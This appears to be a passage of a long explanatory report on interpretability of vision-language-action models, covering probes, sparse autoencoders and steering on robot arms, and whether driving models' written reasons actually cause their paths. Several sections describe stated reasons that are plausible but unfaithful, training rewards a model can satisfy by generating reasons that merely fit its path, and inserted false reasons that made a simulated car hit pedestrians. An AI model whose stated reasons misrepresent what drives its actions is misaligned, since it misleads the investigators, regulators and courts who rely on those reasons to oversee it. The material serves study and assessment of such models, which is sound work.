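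To support the claim, engineers would have to find the internal signal for a child, show that changing it changes the braking, and show that it responds to a child who is alone and in the rain. If the signal worked the same way after an update, they would have better reason to count the miles driven before the update. They could also look for signals that distinguish a test from a real street and check whether those affect the braking. Failing to find such a signal would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the search could have missed it.

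Even a correct mechanism can fail too often, so the maker would still need failure rates from driving and simulation. Replaying the scene with the adult erased would also distinguish the two vans, without anyone looking inside them. But someone would first have to suspect that the adult's presence mattered, and interpretability would be most useful for finding dependencies that nobody suspected.

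No published safety case for a driverless car is known to rely on interpretability. Companies publish only part of their evidence, so an internal case might. Farrell and colleagues describe a research project on an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle that comes somewhat closer to doing so. The project combined a structured safety argument with formal verification of the neural networks that process sonar images. Such verification typically proves that small changes to an image cannot change the network's output beyond a set limit, and engineers can prove that without knowing what any internal signal represents.

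## Looking inside the model that moves the machine

Researchers have looked for internal signals, like the van's possible signal for a child, mostly in VLAs that move robot arms, because anyone can download several of these models. The methods come from work on language models and are new to robotics. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) described their work in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first attempt to apply these methods to large robotics models.

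### Recording the activity and training a probe

At every step, each layer of a VLA produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each patch of the camera image and each word of the instruction. In the language-model part of π0.5, each activation contains 2,048 numbers. Engineers run the robot through many episodes, or attempts at a task, and save the activations with a note of what was happening. Saving one layer's activations over 2,000 episodes takes about 3.5 terabytes, according to Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They therefore averaged the activations over all patches and words, which left one list per step.

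The simplest way to read an activation is a probe, a small formula that predicts a known fact from it:

$$\hat{\xi} = w^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{\xi}$ is the predicted fact, such as the height of the gripper. Engineers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize the errors on recordings where they know the true height. They then check the probe on recordings they held back.

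In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on four VLAs. The probes predicted the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They predicted the robot's next movement less well, and the R² for those predictions was about a third lower on real-world recordings than on simulated ones.

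A probe can score well without revealing much about the model. Some of these models receive the arm's position as an input, so a probe that recovers it may show only that the model hasn't discarded it yet. The policy may also never use the information that a probe finds. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on a VLA's late layers that could tell, with over 99 percent accuracy, what type of instruction it had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Similarly, an accurate probe for "child" in a van's driving model wouldn't show that the van takes children into account when it drives.

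An earlier workshop version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, based on three policies, concluded that "vision completely dominates language" and that robots given no instruction succeeded about as often as usual. The revised study covers five VLAs and more than 420,000 runs, and its results are more mixed.

| Model and type of task | Success with the correct instruction | Success with no instruction |
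|---|---|---|
| π0.5, scene suggests the task | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, scene allows several tasks | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene suggests the task | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene allows several tasks | 98.0% | 12.0% |

The models rely mostly on visual input and need the instruction when the scene fits more than one task. Telling a household robot "don't touch the stove" may therefore have no effect in a kitchen where every recorded training episode involved the stove.

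### Splitting the activity into features

Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It addresses the problem that a single number in an activation rarely has a meaning a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies the method to failure detection, attributes this to superposition. The network represents more things than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many of them.

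The autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the activation $x$ into a code in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that code:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, which is what researchers mean by a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. In a common version, training minimises

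$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0$$

The first term measures how badly the reconstruction fits, and the second penalises active features. If $\lambda$ were zero, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once, and they would probably be as hard to read as the original numbers. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Swann and colleagues instead limited the number of active features directly, keeping at most the 100 strongest of 2,048 at each moment.

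Neither term in the training loss rewards features for being meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. For one large autoencoder, only 30 percent of the features were shared across training runs. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

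Swann and colleagues ran a similar check on π0.5 with seven autoencoders and found that the strongest features in an example episode recurred consistently across them. This is reassuring about strong features in ordinary episodes, but a feature for something rare could still appear in one autoencoder but not another.

### Naming the features and testing the names

Engineers name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. Swann and colleagues found one that became active when the gripper grasped an object and again when it put the object down. It became active twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another feature was active while the arm carried something, and its activity increased as the arm approached the destination.

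A name for a feature is only a guess if it is based on a few video frames. Swann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in episodes they hadn't used to choose the name, and searched the whole dataset for the feature's strongest activations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, which first identifies events in the robot's behaviour without using the autoencoder and then scores each feature by how well it matches them. This makes it harder for researchers to invent a name that just happens to fit the frames.

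In a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues matched 95 to a recognisable event or scene. But most features were "memorised", meaning they responded to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. Such a feature in the van might respond to one street in the training data where a child ran out, but not to the next street.

| Model and training data | Share of features classed as memorised |
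|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated table-top tasks with 10 goals | 99.6% |
| π0.5, a wider set of simulated tasks (LIBERO) | 97.4% |
| π0.5, real recordings from many places (DROID) | 89.2% |

These figures are averages over several layers and come from a classifier trained on only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset. It classified almost all of those 30 correctly, but the researchers had left ambiguous features out of the set. They recommend comparing the percentages with one another instead of relying on the absolute values. The comparison suggests that varied training data produces more general features.

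The classifier would probably work badly for rare events on a road. Its formula for the DROID recordings gives a lot of weight to the share of episodes in which a feature appears. For example, a feature might become active once in each episode where it appears, for 5 percent of the episode's length, with a peak strength of 0.5. The formula gives this feature a 77 percent probability of being general if it appears in 90 percent of episodes, but only 29 percent if it appears in 1 percent. A general feature for "child between parked cars" could easily be classified as memorised, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge that this happens to some general features because they are active so rarely.

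### Steering

To find out whether the policy acts through a feature, engineers change the feature while the model runs. The usual method adds its direction to the activation, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Swann and colleagues did this with a feature that was normally active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. In three simulated tasks, the arm moved to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. When they added the "carrying" feature instead, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In one run it pushed the basket out of the way.

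These results are good evidence that the two features can influence movement. Many other features with equally clear names had little or unpredictable effect. All the steering tests in the March 2026 version of the study were in simulation, though Grant and colleagues credit the group with also steering a real arm's choice of object.

A successful steering test shows that the policy responds when someone adds the feature, but not that the feature caused a movement in a particular episode. To test that, engineers would replay the episode and remove the feature at the moment it was active. This test can also mislead. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, nothing happened in 28 to 92 percent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. They think models spread a concept over several features, so the others can make up for the missing one.

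#### Slow, fast, low and high

Häon and colleagues steered VLAs without an autoencoder. Each layer of a language model has thousands of units, and each unit adds a fixed list of numbers, called a value vector, to the running result. The researchers compared each value vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words it made more probable. One vector in the language model behind π0, for example, raised the probability of "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". They picked groups of 10 or 20 vectors that made words such as "slow" or "fast" more probable and forced those vectors to be active.

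In simulation, OpenVLA attempted ten long tasks ten times each. The "fast" groups produced movements that were on average 27.73 percent larger than those from the "slow" groups. This figure doesn't include a comparison with the unmodified model, so the difference could come mostly from the "slow" groups.

The tests on a real UR5 arm suggest that it did. Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as if they were words, on 75 episodes of putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate. The episodes varied in height or speed, but the instructions never mentioned this. The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors gave the slowest movements, while the "high" and "fast" vectors gave results similar to the unmodified model's. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified model's movements, and the researchers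 measured what the steered versions proposed at each step. An arm that followed the "slow" proposals might have behaved differently.

Häon and colleagues point out that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. An engineer who steered the van towards "slow" near schools would have to check whether this made the van careful or stuck.

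#### A controller built on a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues combine a probe with steering. Their controller reads a quantity from the activation and leaves the model alone if the value is within the permitted range. If the value is too high, it adds the smallest change that brings the probe's prediction back to the limit $\xi_{\max}$:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

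Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the probe's weights are 3 and 4, so $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 25. The probe predicts a lift of 0.15 metres, and the limit is 0.10. The controller adds −0.05/25 times each weight, which is −0.006 to the first number and −0.008 to the second. The prediction falls by 3 × 0.006 + 4 × 0.008, or 0.05, to exactly the limit.

The researchers tested the controller on π0.5 in one simulated test with 100 starting positions and three tests on a real arm with 50 runs per method. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted.

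| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

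The controller added about 1 percent to the computing time. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety. The formula keeps the probe's prediction within the limit, but the robot can still act differently from the prediction, and in about a quarter of the runs it put a finger in the coffee. The perfect scores come from 50 runs each, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could be as high as 6 percent.

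They also set limits on how high the arm lifted an object. Value vectors kept the object below a maximum height in about 74 percent of runs but never got it up to a required minimum, which matches what Häon and colleagues found with "low" and "high". Cutting off movement commands that would exceed the limit worked well and requires no knowledge of the model's internal activity. An ordinary filter on the output is therefore the obvious choice for a speed or height limit. Internal steering is more useful for a rule like "no metal in the blender", because the movement command alone doesn't show what the gripper is holding.

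Steering can also make a robot better at its tasks. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* compares the model's activity in successful and failed runs and pushes it towards the activity seen in successful ones. Success rates rose by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. But an approving authority would regard a policy with a controller attached as a changed product, and the maker would have to test the two together.

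### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues went further and replaced whole sets of activations. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then gave the model a different scene and instruction and overwrote some of its activations with the recorded ones. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 percent of cases over 1,968 episodes.

On a real UR10e arm, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it put a plush toy in a bowl, then replayed that activity after an instruction to stack blocks. The arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. With the tasks swapped, it followed the recording in all 26. It never did so without the replay. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm reached for the old location in all 50 runs. They conclude that the activity represents a path to fixed coordinates rather than something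 like "pick up the toy, wherever it is".

The experiment overwrote activity in the last two of the 18 layers in the action expert, the part of π0.5 that generates movements. Overwriting activity this late is close to replaying the recorded movements themselves, so a high score is less surprising than it sounds. When nothing was overwritten, the same policy reached for the object in its new place. The experiment therefore describes the last stage of the computation and doesn't show that the policy ignores where things are.

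The result also varies with the model and how it is measured. For another VLA, GR00T N1.5, the recorded task prevailed in 57.0 percent of cases when the researchers compared movement commands, but in 6.7 percent when they compared the gripper's velocity. An assessor who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the model than one who saw both.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence about what each part of a VLA does. Grant and colleagues left out the instruction and edited the activity in the language-model part, at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of five VLAs, the robot again chose the right goal, while random edits of the same size had no such effect. The language-model part apparently represents the goal, and the action expert represents the movement. An engineer who wants to know why a robot with this design picked up the fork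 should probably start with the language-model part.

### When the tools give plausible but meaningless numbers

The tools in this section rely on properties of language models that VLAs often lack. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* names seven of these properties and sorts VLAs by design into seven types. Each type lacks two to six of the properties. The tools still produce reasonable-looking numbers when properties are missing, but the numbers no longer mean what they do for a language model. Two of the missing properties are easy to illustrate with π0.5.

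A language model ends with a single table that converts its internal activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Engineers can apply the table to earlier layers to see which words score highest there, and Häon and colleagues used the same idea to interpret value vectors. This makes sense for OpenVLA, which picks its movements from the table as if they were words. In π0.5, the action expert generates the final movement without using the table. An engineer can still apply the table to the language-model part and get a ranking of words, but finding "stop" at the top wouldn't be enough to conclude that the robot was about to stop, because the robot doesn't choose its movement from that ranking.

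The other property is that the network runs once for each output. A language model runs once per word, so one recording covers the whole computation behind that word. The action expert in π0.5 uses flow matching, so it runs several times for each movement. Swann and colleagues recorded its activity only in the final pass. A feature could matter a lot in the first pass, when the direction of the movement is still open, and hardly at all in the last. An engineer who switched it off only in the last pass might see no change and wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use it.

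Grant and colleagues found that a reconstruction of a model's activity can score well and still make the model fail. They trained an autoencoder on π0.5's activity after averaging it over the 50 future movements that the model plans at once. The reconstruction captured more than 95 percent of the variation, but putting it back into the model cut the success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, because the averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The same kind of averaging raised the success rate of another model, X-VLA, from 51 to 80 percent. A maker that reports a reconstruction score should therefore also report how the machine performs with the reconstruction in place.

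### What exists for driving networks

Researchers studying driving networks have mostly looked at which parts of the image matter. In 2017, engineers at NVIDIA studied PilotNet, a network that steered a test car directly from camera images. They identified the pixels that seemed to matter most, such as those showing lane markings and other cars, and shifted them sideways. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. This shows that the network used those objects, but not how it represented them.

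Tas and Wagner's *Words in Motion*, first released in 2024, is closer to the robot studies. They used probes, steering and sparse autoencoders on research networks that forecast how road users will move. They could read properties such as speed and direction of travel from a network's internal activity, and change a forecast by shifting that activity along the direction that matched a property. These networks only forecast motion and do not drive a car.

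Comparable public studies of the networks in commercial driverless cars seem rare or nonexistent. Outsiders can't do this research on their own, because companies such as Waymo and Tesla don't release those networks. The companies may have done it internally without publishing the results.

### Does it represent pedestrians outside crosswalks?

An assessor deciding on the van might ask its maker whether the network represents pedestrians who are outside crosswalks, as the boy was. Current methods can answer some parts of this question much better than others.

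| What the assessor wants to know | Method | What the maker has to provide | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone read such a pedestrian from the network's activity? | A probe, tested on new streets | Recorded activations and labelled scenes | Simple facts such as gripper position, in VLAs that anyone can download |
| Does the van brake because of this signal? | Steering and removal in a simulator | A way to change activations while the network runs | Some features, mainly in π0.5 and OpenVLA |
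| Will the van brake in every such scene? | Driving and simulation tests | The van and a credible simulator | No internal method has shown this for any model |

The first part requires carefully chosen scenes. If every recording without a crosswalk also shows a pedestrian in the road, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting missing stripes. The maker would need recordings with and without a pedestrian, both where there is a crosswalk and where there isn't. It should also test the probe in rain and darkness, and on children as well as adults.

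For the second part, the maker could strengthen and weaken the signal in a simulator and measure the braking, with random changes of the same size for comparison. It could also change the image instead of the network. *Embodied Interpretability* does this with robots, covering regions of the camera image to estimate how much each affects the next movement.

All of this requires the maker's cooperation. An outside laboratory can run the tests on π0.5 today because it can download the model. To test a commercial van, it would need the trained network, the software to run it and the recorded scenes. The approval rules discussed earlier don't require the maker to provide the network.

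Suppose the maker searches and finds no such signal. The network could still have one, for any of these reasons:

- The probe may be too simple. A linear formula can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.
- The engineers may have looked in the wrong layer, or in only one of several passes.
- Averaging may have hidden it. With three cameras and 256 patches per image, a distant pedestrian who fills three patches contributes 3/768, or 0.4 percent, to an average over the images.
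- The recordings may contain too few such pedestrians for an autoencoder to devote a feature to them.
- The autoencoder may have split the activity differently, as Paulo and Belrose's experiment suggests, so that "pedestrian outside a crosswalk" is a combination of several features with other names.

So an authority shouldn't pass or fail a van based only on whether someone found the feature. The search is more useful for deciding what to test next. If strengthening a "crosswalk" feature made the van brake harder for the same pedestrian, the maker would have a reason to run hundreds of simulated scenes with people crossing far from any crosswalk. The authority could use the results as evidence even if it doubted that the feature was correctly named.

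## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Some driving models generate a written reason, such as "slow down, pedestrian entering", before they output a path. An investigator could read that reason in the log instead of searching the network for an internal signal that represents a child. But the stated reason may have had little influence on the path, and researchers have only recently started testing driving models for this.

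Older kinds of explanation had the same problem. Heat maps colour the parts of a camera image that most affected a network's output, similar to the pixels NVIDIA's engineers identified in PilotNet. A heat map might show that the pixels on the boy affected the van's network, but not whether they made it brake or speed up. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still drew nearly the same map.

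Developers also built text generators that summarise a car's movement after the fact, like the one that produced the message in the van's app. They often trained these generators on sentences by people who had watched someone else drive, so the generators learned what an onlooker would say.

### How Alpamayo gets from a reason to a path

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of driving VLAs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how one version works:

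1. A language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It generates a short reason, which usually contains a decision and its cause, such as nudging left because a stopped truck blocks the right side.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the language model's internal activity for the images, the motion and the reason. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, which together give a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

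In a test car, the whole cycle took 99 milliseconds. In symbols, let $x$ be the images and other inputs, $c$ the reason and $a$ the path:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

The reason comes before the path and can influence it. But the action expert also receives $x$, so it could compute the path from the images without using the reason.

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with labelled reasons. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. Labellers picked each decision from a fixed list, using the six seconds of video after it to identify it. To keep later events out of the stated causes, they could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the labels are an onlooker's account of why each car moved as it did.

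Regulators and courts have good reasons to want such a log. An end-to-end van may have no readable step between camera and throttle, and the log would supply one. The model generates each reason before a collision, and so before any lawsuit over it. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain each decision behind its possible school-bus violations, and a company with a log of reasons could answer quickly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that people can compare the text with traffic rules. They also warn that the text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the movement.

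### Plausible or faithful

Suppose the van's log contains "Resume speed since the pedestrian has cleared our lane", followed by a path on which the van speeds up. The sentence is plausible because it fits the path and a driver might say it. It is faithful only if the pedestrian clearing the lane is what made the van speed up.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, also separate faithful reasoning from useful reasoning. Generating a reason can make a model drive better even if the reason doesn't accurately describe how the model chose its path. NVIDIA found that its model left the road 35 percent less often in simulation than a version without reasons, but this improvement doesn't show that the reasons are faithful.

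Under the strictest definition that Foutter and colleagues give, the images may affect the path only through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. This would be dangerous, since one wrong word could steer the car into a wall. The practical tests are weaker, and check whether the path changes when the words change, whether the words change when the scene does, and whether the words describe the path at all. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

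### Changing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models by keeping the scene unchanged, editing the model's own reason, and having the model compute the path again. Some edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with filler of the same length. Others changed the decision by inserting one from another scene, negating it with a template, or having a language model rewrite it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

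A path can shift slightly when any word changes, even if the meaning doesn't. The researchers therefore also tried a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect. To put the result on a scale, they compared it with what happened when they blanked the cameras:

$$\text{effect of an edit} = \frac{D(\text{edited}) - D(\text{paraphrased})}{D(\text{cameras blanked})}$$

$D$ is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one. If an edit moves the path by 1.0 metre, a paraphrase by 0.4 metres and blanking the cameras by 3 metres, the effect is (1.0 − 0.4)/3, or 20 percent.

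The table gives these effects as percentages, calculated from the average distances that Manalu and colleagues report. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are sets of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
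| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |

AutoVLA and ORION react mostly to whether normal text is present. Telling ORION to do the opposite of its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the text's meaning, but the strongest edit moved its path by only 19.46 percent of the camera effect.

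On average, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing the reason did, although a false reason can push the model off its path. The model's own reason may usually add little to what the action expert already gets from the images.

The 19.46 percent figure corresponds to a shift of 0.64 metres on average and 2.09 metres at the end of the path, which is easily enough to decide whether a van hits a boy. But the shift is small compared with what a changed reason can call for. If a car travelling at 10 m/s fully obeyed a change from "stop" to "maintain speed", it would be about 39 metres further along after 6.4 seconds, assuming it would otherwise have braked at 2 m/s². The camera scale can't settle whether the text has a large effect, because a model that drives much the same with its cameras blanked would have a small denominator, which would make its text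 look influential. It would be more informative to compare the shift with the one that the new sentence calls for. That would also show whether the car obeyed the edit or did the opposite, which can't be determined from the distance alone.

### Erasing the object

In a second test, Manalu and colleagues removed the object the model had named. They marked it in every frame, used an image editor to fill in the background, and ran the model again to generate a new reason and a new path. They chose the editor by having five people rate the results of three tools, partly because a leftover shadow or a red glow from a tail light could reveal the object. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

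None of the new reasons treated the erased object as present or relevant. This is encouraging, because it means the models weren't just producing stock phrases about trucks and pedestrians. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

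A model that only captions the image would also stop mentioning an erased truck, so the test shows that the stated reason depends on the scene but doesn't show that it determines how the car drives. The test also covers only objects that the model named. If the van actually brakes for adults at the kerb but its reasons mention children, erasing the child would leave the real cause in place. Testers would also have to erase objects that the reason doesn't mention and check whether the path changes.

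### Left, right and curving roads

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons describe the path. For every scene in which the reason specified left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model | Scenes where the path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
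| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The reasons given by the two Alpamayo models match the car's direction about as often as a coin toss would. An investigator who takes the word "left" in one of these reasons literally learns nothing about which way the car was about to go.

But the endpoint is a poor measure of a nudge. NVIDIA's labelling rules define an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset, so a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds. Curves add a larger error. At 15 m/s, a car travels 96 metres in that time. If the road bends right with a radius of 500 metres, the path ends about 9 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which far outweighs a half-metre nudge to the left. Measuring the car's largest offset from the centre of its lane would be fairer. The coin-toss result could therefore be partly or even mostly an artefact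 of using the endpoint, though that doesn't show that the reasons are accurate.

AutoVLA's high score has a different weakness. Its paths nearly always ended on the side the text stated, but they barely changed when the researchers changed the stated decision. Perhaps the text and the path both follow the driving instruction AutoVLA receives, such as "turn left". The text can describe a path accurately without influencing how the model chose it.

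### What other tests found

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached a similar conclusion about ORION by a different method. They ran it in CARLA, the driving simulator that also supplied its training data. ORION's text and movements agreed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. However, further tests showed that the text affected the planned movement apparently regardless of its meaning. The researchers took a text that had made the car plan to brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road, which shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

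In the same simulator, Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its stated reasons. On an empty road, when its reason mentioned a nonexistent car, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. In another test, the road was blocked and the researchers kept inserting the false reason that it was clear. The car hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. Without the false reason, it stopped every time.

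Nguyen and colleagues call this link strong and Manalu and colleagues consider it weak, but their results are compatible. CARLA's graphics were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. They also inserted the false reason at every step, so small shifts could add up. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings and computed one path at a time.

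Nguyen and colleagues also ran into a measurement problem much like the one with nudges. Alpamayo-1.5's text and movement agreed in only 13 percent of cases at 10 to 20 metres from a blocking car. By then the car it was driving had already slowed to a crawl, while the text still contained "decelerate".

*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much someone could learn about a planned path from the stated reason alone. A separate language model read Alpamayo's reasons for 1,181 clips and predicted whether each planned path would come to a stop. It was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for always guessing "no stop", so the reasons carry some information, but not a great deal.

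Alpamayo reuses its sentences. It gave only 258 different reasons across the clips, and 36.9 percent of clips shared their wording with a clip that ended the opposite way. The most common sentence, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanied planned paths from 10 to 208 metres long. Such a sentence may be true each time and still leave out what an investigator needs to know. Feng and colleagues also showed that tampering with the camera input can change the path without changing a word of the reason.

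*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what causes what in a driving scene, but didn't test the models' own reasons. In the paper's example, a green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 46 percent, given the mix of yes/no and four-option questions, and four models scored below that.

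Models that answered well didn't predict paths more accurately. But with at most 13 models, only a correlation above roughly 0.55 would have been statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate one.

All these studies agree that when driving and stated reasons are measured separately, good results on both don't show that one produced the other. They differ on how closely the two are linked, largely because they measure different things and test models that are built differently.

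### Can training tighten the link?

NVIDIA tries to make the model's path match its stated reason more closely through reinforcement learning. A simple program converts the path into manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" and compares them with the decision stated in the reason. The model receives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. NVIDIA reports that this training, which also rewards good reasons and good paths, raised consistency by 37 percent.

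The model can earn this reward by learning to follow its stated reason or by learning to generate a reason that fits the path it would have taken anyway. The score rises equally in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the reason affected the path.

Editing a driving model's stated reason can test whether its path depends on that reason. The public version of Alpamayo-R1 apparently lacks the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA's paper describes, while Alpamayo-1.5 has it. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted reasons had three to five times as much effect on 1.5 as on R1, and in Manalu and colleagues' tests, 1.5 responded more strongly than R1 to all three changes of decision. This is decent evidence that training can make a path depend more on the stated reason, but it isn't conclusive because, according to Nguyen and colleagues, 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training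 data.

Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check a driving model's outputs on five points, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. On German roads, 61.4 percent of its outputs passed all five, compared with 43.4 percent for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

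Google's Gemini model supplied the labels for Pinocchio's training and also scored the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores well. Gemini's judgments matched those of most human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of the examples. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can pass every check and still not compute its path from its stated reasons.

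They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded to the hazard in both its words and its path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6 percent of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 percent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. These counts are too small to show that one model is better.

A maker that claims to have made a model's actions depend more on its stated reasons should therefore run the editing test on the same model before and after training, with edits not used in training. The maker may also have reasons not to want a strong dependence. Alpamayo-1.5 hit simulated pedestrians because its path depended on its text, and a wrong sentence can't cause a crash if the text has no effect on the path. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness.

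Generating text also takes time. In one comparison that Tang and colleagues list, a model that used hidden internal steps instead of readable text took 4.46 seconds rather than 6.58 and drove about equally well. If more developers make that change, the written reasons may disappear before anyone has established how far to trust them.

### What a witness could truthfully say

Suppose the van's maker sends an engineer to testify about the sentence "Resume speed since the pedestrian has cleared our lane". The tests limit what she can honestly claim, regardless of how courts treat such evidence.

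| Statement | Could she truthfully make it? |
|---|---|
| "The model generated this sentence and then this path." | Yes, if the log is complete and has reliable timestamps. |
| "The sentence matches what the van did." | Yes, after comparing the two. |
| "The network didn't detect the boy." | No. The sentence covers only what the model put into words. |
| "The sentence affected the path." | Only after replaying this scene with other sentences. |
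| "The van sped up because the pedestrian had cleared the lane." | No. The boy was still there, and the sentence alone doesn't show what caused the movement. |

For the replay, she would need the same software version, the sensor data and the model's random starting values. She would delete the sentence, try a few paraphrases, and then insert "Stop, the pedestrian is still in our lane". If the van stopped only with the inserted sentence, she could say that a correct sentence would have prevented the collision, at least in the replay. If it also stopped with the original sentence deleted, she could say that the false sentence helped to cause the collision. If the van sped up regardless of the text, she would have to tell the court that the reason in the log was probably not why it sped up.

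## Watching the machine while it acts

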